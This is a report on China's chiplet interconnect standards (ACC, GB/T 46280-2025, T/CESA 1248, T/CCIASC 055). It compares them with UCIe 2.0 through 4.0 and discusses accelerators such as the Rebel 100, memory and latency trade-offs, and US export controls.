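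In 2024, driving chips built from the two new chiplets received ASIL-B certification under ISO 26262, the international standard for the safety of car electronics. ASIL levels run from A to D, with D the strictest, and concern how well a system avoids and handles dangerous faults, not how fast it runs. After certification, a carmaker must still choose the chip, and a factory and a packaging company must produce it in volume.

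| Product | Development | Testing or certification | Sales reported by Gabriella or IC Online |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qiming 930 | Launched February 2023 | Domestic packaging trial, tests with partners | None |
| PB Link | Introduced 2023 | None reported | Licences to unnamed companies |
| Qiming 935 and AI chiplet | Taped out | ASIL-B in 2024 for driving chips that use them | None |

Polar Bear Tech's move into cars fits the automotive draft of ACC, but IC Online does not say whether the certified chips follow that draft or whether they use PB Link. They probably do use PB Link, since the company designed both the interface and the chiplets.

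### Links inside data-centre accelerators

The account of ACC's release and the articles on PB Link do not name any data-centre accelerator that uses either interface. PB Link's licensees could include a maker of data-centre chips, but Gabriella does not identify them.

TechInsights' *Baidu Kunlunxin P800 AI Accelerator Interconnect and Packaging Analysis* (2026) describes two versions of Baidu's P800 chip. A Chinese manufacturer packaged one with a single large silicon interposer, and Samsung packaged the other with its I-CubeS4 technology. The two 2.5D packages are pin-compatible, so a server maker can use either without redesigning the circuit board. The public summary of the analysis does not name a die-to-die interface.

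The P800 may not need an interface like ACC or UCIe. Chip designers often use a silicon interposer to connect a single processor die to its HBM stacks, as Nvidia did with the H100, so an interposer is poor evidence that an accelerator has several processor dies. The connection to HBM follows a separate memory standard rather than ACC or UCIe.

Huawei's Ascend 910C combines two processor dies in one package. Like AMD and Nvidia, Huawei controls the design of both dies, so it can connect them with a proprietary link. It has also researched chiplets extensively. Reuters counted over 900 chiplet-related patent applications and grants from Huawei in China in 2022, up from 30 in 2017. Ascend chips most likely use a proprietary link, but this evidence does not confirm it.

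### How much the interface matters

Chinese accelerators have reached substantial volumes without any documented use of ACC. *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that Alibaba has delivered over 100,000 of its Zhenwu 810E chips. At least nine Chinese companies, including Huawei and Baidu, have passed 10,000 shipments or orders. The market research firm TrendForce expects Chinese suppliers to hold half of the country's AI chip market in 2026.

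According to CSIS, export controls on manufacturing equipment have kept Chinese factories from moving effectively beyond 7 nm. A better die-to-die link does not give those factories a more advanced manufacturing process.

Memory can limit an accelerator far more than the link between its dies. Suppose a language model has 100 GB of weights, the numbers it learned in training, split equally between two dies. To produce one token (a short piece of text), each die reads its 50 GB, which takes 50 milliseconds if its memory supplies 1 TB/s. The dies also exchange intermediate results. With 80 layers and two exchanges of 8,192 two-byte numbers per layer, they send about 2.6 MB in each direction. A 1 TB/s link carries that in 2.6 microseconds, and an extra 20 nanoseconds of latency per exchange adds only 3.2 microseconds. Doubling the memory speed would therefore save 25 milliseconds per token,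 compared with about one microsecond from doubling the link speed.

The link matters more when the chip serves many users at once, because each reading of the weights serves all of them but the dies must exchange data separately for each user. With 1,000 users, the exchanges in this example take 2.6 milliseconds. The link matters most if software treats the two dies as one processor and lets each read the other's memory freely, because the link may then have to carry nearly as much data as the memory supplies.

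Assembly can also waste scarce memory. If a package has two processor dies and eight HBM stacks, and each bonds correctly 99% of the time, all ten bond correctly in only about 90% of packages. Unless the manufacturer can repair the others, it loses roughly one package in ten, including the memory.

HBM also undermines ACC's main cost advantage. Each HBM stack typically has over a thousand data connections, too many for the coarse wiring of an ordinary substrate, so designers normally use an interposer or a silicon bridge. An accelerator with HBM therefore already needs advanced packaging, and its designer can often run a dense parallel link between the processor dies over the same silicon. ACC makes more sense for chips that use ordinary memory, such as processors for cars, where avoiding an interposer can still save money.

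## UCIe's later versions and China's national standard, 2024 to 2026

Two events within two weeks in August 2025 changed ACC's position. UCIe doubled its top lane speed, including in the standard packages ACC was designed for, and China issued a national chiplet interface standard with its own design for those packages.

### UCIe 2.0, 3.0 and 4.0

| Version | Release | Top lane speed, 2D and 2.5D | Main additions |
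|---|---|---|---|
| UCIe 2.0 | August 2024 | 32 GT/s | Vertically stacked dies, common tools for testing and management |
| UCIe 3.0 | August 2025 | 64 GT/s | Speeds of 48 and 64 GT/s, recalibration while running |
| UCIe 4.0 | November 2026 | 64 GT/s | Memory protocol, optional low-power profile, security checks |

UCIe 2.0 did not change the speeds in 2D and 2.5D packages. Lanes between its stacked dies run at no more than 4 GT/s, but there are many of them because the contacts can cover the whole face of a die. With contacts 9 µm apart, a square millimetre holds about 12,300. If all of them carried data at 0.5 GB/s each, the total would be about 6,200 GB/s. Das Sharma gives 4,000 GB/s, which would leave about a third of the contacts for power, clocks and control. Stacking dies requires more precise assembly than placing them side by side, so UCIe 2.0 did not threaten ACC's low-cost market.

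UCIe 3.0 was a more direct challenge. On 5 August 2025 the UCIe Consortium (2025) added data rates of 48 and 64 GT/s for both standard and advanced packages. According to StorageNewsletter (2025), UCIe 3.0 is compatible with all earlier versions and lets one chiplet signal the whole package to slow down or shut down in an emergency. SemiWiki's *UCIe 3.0 Wiki* adds that the sideband can now reach 100 mm, which helps in large packages.

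The higher speeds take UCIe past 32 Gb/s per lane, its previous maximum and ACC's minimum. ACC's published speed, "32G or more", has no upper limit, so ACC may go higher, but designers no longer need it just to exceed 32 Gb/s.

The faster lanes also weaken ACC's case on die edge. Sending 1 TB/s each way took about 9 mm of edge in a standard package at 32 GT/s. If the contacts keep the same layout, 64 GT/s cuts that to about 4.5 mm. UCIe 4.0's tighter layout carries about 20% more data per millimetre, reducing the edge needed to 3.7 mm. ACC could still have an advantage in reach, because faster signals weaken more over the same wire and a coarse Chinese substrate may not carry 64 GT/s as far as it carries 32 GT/s.

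UCIe 4.0 came out on 12 November 2026. Its memory protocol, UCIe.mem, connects a processor to a separate chiplet that controls the memory, so a designer can add memory without redesigning the processor. In a press release that TechPowerUp published as *UCIe Consortium Advances from Chiplet Connectivity to System-Level Integration with UCIe 4.0*, the consortium promises data efficiency of up to 93.75% (240 useful bytes in every 256) and about 2.5 TB/s per millimetre of die edge.

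That bandwidth almost certainly requires advanced packaging. UCIe 1.0 reached 1,317 GB/s per millimetre in an advanced package at 32 GT/s. Doubling this for 64 GT/s and multiplying by 93.75% gives 2,469 GB/s, very close to the advertised figure. The same calculation for a standard package gives only about 420 GB/s.

*UCIe 4.0 brings memory into chiplets* (Peddie, 2026) reports that the low-power profile cuts link power by 30% to 80% at 64 GT/s if the two dies come from similar process generations, share voltage supplies and sit less than about 5 mm apart. A package that combines a 7 nm processor with a 28 nm chiplet would probably not qualify. The consortium's press release instead claims "30-80% greater energy efficiency", which is a smaller saving. A 4-watt link would draw 0.8 to 2.8 watts by Peddie's wording and 2.2 to 3.1 watts by the consortium's.

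### UCIe in a working accelerator

Products lag well behind these specifications. As of August 2026, three years after the consortium released UCIe 1.1, AMD (2026) listed support for that version in some of its Versal RF chips, which customers can reconfigure for radio equipment.

The South Korean company Rebellions presented its Rebel 100 AI accelerator in early 2026 at ISSCC, the main academic conference for chip design. According to 3DTested, the Rebel 100 was one of the first accelerators to join several processor dies with UCIe's advanced-package version, and adoption of the standard had been slow until then. The accelerator has four 320 mm² dies, each with its own 36 GB stack of high-bandwidth memory, all on a silicon interposer from Samsung.

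| | Rebel 100 | UCIe 1.0, advanced package |
|---|---|---|
| Lane speed | 16 Gb/s | up to 32 Gb/s |
| Total bandwidth between dies | 4 TB/s | depends on the number of modules |
| Latency | about 11 ns | under 2 ns (target) |

The total bandwidth is consistent with four dies arranged in a square, with a link along each side. If each link uses four modules of 64 lanes, and each lane runs at 16 Gb/s, the four links together carry 4 × 4 × 64 × 16 Gb/s, or about 2 TB/s, in each direction.

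The 11 ns latency, or 33 clock cycles at 3 GHz, is more than five times the target that Das Sharma presented in 2023, although the two figures may not cover exactly the same circuits. Rebellions still considers this fast enough to run the four dies as a single processor, with each die able to read the others' memory. ACC's sponsors conceded that latency was its main weakness. The gap between the two standards may be smaller in real products than UCIe's target suggests, but it can't be measured without a latency figure for ACC.

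The Rebel 100's lanes run at half of UCIe 1.0's top speed and half of ACC's stated minimum. The designers could use slow lanes because an interposer has room for so many. The chip is good evidence that UCIe works in an expensive package, but it provides little evidence about how UCIe would work on the organic substrates for which China wanted ACC.

### The five parts of GB/T 46280-2025

China's State Administration for Market Regulation (SAMR) and its standards body issued GB/T 46280-2025 on 19 August 2025, and it took effect on 1 March 2026. "GB" stands for *guobiao* (national standard), and "T" marks the standard as recommended, so companies don't have to follow it unless a contract or regulation requires it. Standards marked only "GB" are compulsory.

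Part 1 sets out general principles and definitions. Part 2, SAMR's *GB/T 46280.2-2025 Specification for chiplet interconnection interface* (2025), covers the protocol layer. It has rules for AXI, custom protocols, and a high-bandwidth memory access interface called HAI. ACC's automotive draft and UCIe can also carry AXI. China therefore had a memory protocol in its chiplet standard fifteen months before UCIe 4.0, although HAI and UCIe.mem may work quite differently.

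Part 3, SAMR's *GB/T 46280.3-2025* (2025), describes a link layer that makes data delivery reliable. The layer divides data into flits, detects errors with checksums, and either corrects them or sends the data again. It can also combine several channels into one wider link. UCIe's adapter performs many of the same functions.

Parts 4 and 5 define separate physical layers for 2D and 2.5D packages. The 2D version in SAMR's *GB/T 46280.4-2025* (2025) spreads data across groups of wires (the English translation calls each group a "lane"), with 38 data wires per group in its example. Designers can add a spare wire to each group. If wire 5 fails, its signal moves to wire 6, wire 6's signal moves to wire 7, and so on until the last signal moves to the spare. The link keeps its full width, whereas a UCIe module in a standard package drops to half width after a fault. Designers can also scramble the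 data with pseudo-random bits, making it less likely that many wires will switch at once and disturb the power supply.

These features suggest that China's national standard for inexpensive packages uses a parallel link like UCIe's, rather than a serial one like ACC's. The public summaries give no lane speed or reach, so it is unclear how well the standard would perform on a poor substrate.

### Who wrote the national standard

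The HiPi Alliance, an industry group based in Beijing's Zhongguancun technology district, led the work under the national committee for integrated-circuit standards. SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standardisation, describes the launch in Beijing on 20 December 2025 in *HiPi Forum Unveils Milestone Chiplet Interconnection Standards*. Drafting and implementing organisations attended, including the China Electronics Standardization Institute (CESI), Huawei's chip-design company HiSilicon and China Mobile's research institute. SESEC doesn't say which of them wrote the text and which only plan to use it.

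It is also unclear whether the people who wrote ACC helped draft the national standard. The full list of its drafters is not readily available, and SESEC mentions neither the Xi'an institute nor the China Chiplet League. Wu Huaqiang, who spoke for the HiPi Alliance at the launch, is a vice president of Tsinghua University, where Yao and Ma also work. But Tsinghua has many chip researchers, so this is weak evidence that the two standards are connected.

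The technical evidence suggests that the national standard, GB/T 46280, was not based on ACC. Parts 2, 3 and 4 cite only other parts of GB/T 46280 as documents that a user must follow, so they do not incorporate ACC by reference. The ACC automotive draft supports CXL 3.0, while Part 2 has no separate rules for CXL. Both documents split the physical layer into a digital or logical part and an electrical part, but PCIe has long done the same. Individual ideas from ACC could have entered the national standard without acknowledgement, but ACC's central serial link does not seem to be among them, at least in the 2D part.

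T/CESA 1248, the other Chinese chiplet standard from 2023, has developed separately. CESA's list of standards projects, *中国电子工业标准化技术协会 2025 年第二批团体标准项目汇总表* (2025), includes a revision of it. The main drafters are the Institute of Computing Technology of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, CESI and three organisations in Wuxi. Hao Qinfen of CCITA holds posts both at the institute and in Wuxi. This strengthens the link between Hao's group and T/CESA 1248, and is one more reason to doubt that CCITA wrote ACC.

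### A Chinese test standard built on UCIe

On 27 February 2026, two days before the national standard took effect, the China Computer Industry Association published T/CCIASC 055, *人工智能芯片 面向芯粒的卡间互联接口测试方法*, a test method for AI chips. It covers packages in which a graphics processor passes data to a communication chiplet, which sends the data to another accelerator card. The test method takes definitions from Part 1 of GB/T 46280 but requires UCIe 2.0 for the link.

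The tests follow UCIe closely. Engineers set both ends of the link to 4, 8, 12, 16, 24 and then 32 GT/s, start the link at each speed, and check that data arrives correctly in both directions. They repeat the check with 16 lanes for a standard package and 64 for an advanced one, the same widths as UCIe's modules. They also corrupt checksums to see whether the link recovers, and force it to run on fewer lanes. ACC does not appear in the document.

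The drafters include CESI, which also supported the launch of the national standard, and the AI chip designers Biren, MetaX, Iluvatar CoreX and Hygon. None of the four designers was on UCIe's 2024 member list. At least part of China's AI chip industry was therefore preparing to test UCIe links without waiting for a domestic replacement. Helping to draft a test method does not prove that any of these companies sells a chip with such a link.

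T/CCIASC 055 stops at 32 GT/s because it specifically cites UCIe 2.0, even though UCIe 3.0 was already six months old. An advantage of citing a fixed version is that Chinese companies could keep using the test method if they ever lost access to later versions of UCIe.

### Can Chinese companies rely on UCIe?

Tom's Hardware argued in 2023 that adopting UCIe made little sense for Chinese companies because of possible export restrictions. UCIe's membership has since grown to more than 150 companies, according to Peddie. The 2024 membership list already included the memory maker ChangXin, the packaging company JCET, the processor designer Zhaoxin, ByteDance's subsidiary Douyin Vision, and Huawei's American research company Futurewei. Companies can join as adopters, which use the finished specification, or as contributors, which can also help write new versions.

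The Export Administration Regulations, the US rules that restrict chip exports, do not apply to published information, broadly meaning information that anyone can obtain and share without restriction. The consortium gives the UCIe specification to members of the public who request it, so there is a good case that it counts as published. The case is weaker if the terms of the free copy forbid recipients to share it. Even then, the US government could not easily take back a document that Chinese engineers have had since 2022.

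The 2023 argument is stronger when applied to the other things a designer needs besides the specification, which are detailed physical-layer circuits adapted to a particular factory's process and the software to check them. A circuit designed for TSMC's 5 nm process is no use at a Chinese 14 nm factory. American suppliers of circuits, software or engineering help may need a licence to serve a Chinese customer. In May 2025 the US government ordered the leading suppliers of chip-design software to stop sales to China, then lifted the order in early July.

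Chinese suppliers can reduce this risk. AkroStar and Innosilicon, both UCIe members, license interface circuits to other chip designers. AkroStar helped draft T/CCIASC 055, as did UniVista, a UCIe member that makes chip-design software. But a Chinese company that builds a UCIe link from domestic circuits still needs a factory to make the die, and the US rules on foreign factories apply to that die whatever interface it uses.

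UCIe members get some protection from one another's patent claims, but a company that only downloads the specification may not. T/CCIASC 055 does not provide this protection either. According to its foreword, the contents may involve patents, and the association takes no responsibility for identifying them. A Chinese company that wants to sell UCIe products abroad therefore has a practical reason to join the consortium.

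### The cost of several standards

Separate standards give buyers fewer combinations of chiplets that work together. Suppose ten companies sell processor chiplets and ten sell accelerators. With one common interface, a buyer can choose from 100 pairs. If both groups split evenly between two interfaces, only 50 pairs remain. A supplier could serve both markets by putting both interfaces on every die, but in the examples by Feng and Ma, an interface takes up 10% of a chiplet. On a 200 mm² die, the second interface would take another 20 mm², and most customers would use only one of the two. Making two versions of the die would avoid the wasted area but require another set of masks.

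This argument is weaker for trade between China and the United States, because export controls already block many sales of advanced dies and a common interface would not make those sales legal. Separate standards do more damage inside China, where suppliers could otherwise sell to one another freely but now have to consider ACC, T/CESA 1248, GB/T 46280 and UCIe.

More Chinese documents are coming. CESA's *28项团体标准编号、名称、主要内容等一览表* (2026) includes T/CESA 1457-2025, which sets requirements for the interconnect chiplets in data-centre AI accelerators. CESA's *中国电子工业标准化技术协会 2025 年第三批团体标准项目汇总表* (2025) lists its main drafters as China Mobile's research institute, the chiplet company Kiwimoore, the server maker Inspur and the telecoms company ZTE. Kiwimoore and ZTE's chip subsidiary, Sanechips, were also on UCIe's member list. Companies that take part in several efforts may keep the standards similar,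 or may only be protecting themselves in case one standard fails.

Supporters of association standards value their speed. 张 and 夏 (2024), in *中关村标准化协会集成电路技术委员会成立*, reported on a new committee for chip standards in Zhongguancun. He Ning told them that such groups should look for openings in fields that international standards did not yet monopolise. This advice is sensible, but by 2024 it offered weak support for another general-purpose link between dies, since UCIe already had more than 130 members. It better supports a specialised standard, such as one designed around the limits of Chinese substrates.

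Other countries also have several competing standards. In October 2025 the Open Compute Project (2025) announced version 2.0 of Bunch of Wires for AI and other memory-intensive work, along with an Arm-led specification for dividing a system into chiplets. The bridging layer that Hao's IEEE group is developing could eventually connect chiplets with different links, though it would use some extra silicon and add some delay. Until then, AXI offers more limited compatibility, since the national standard, UCIe and ACC's automotive draft can all carry it.
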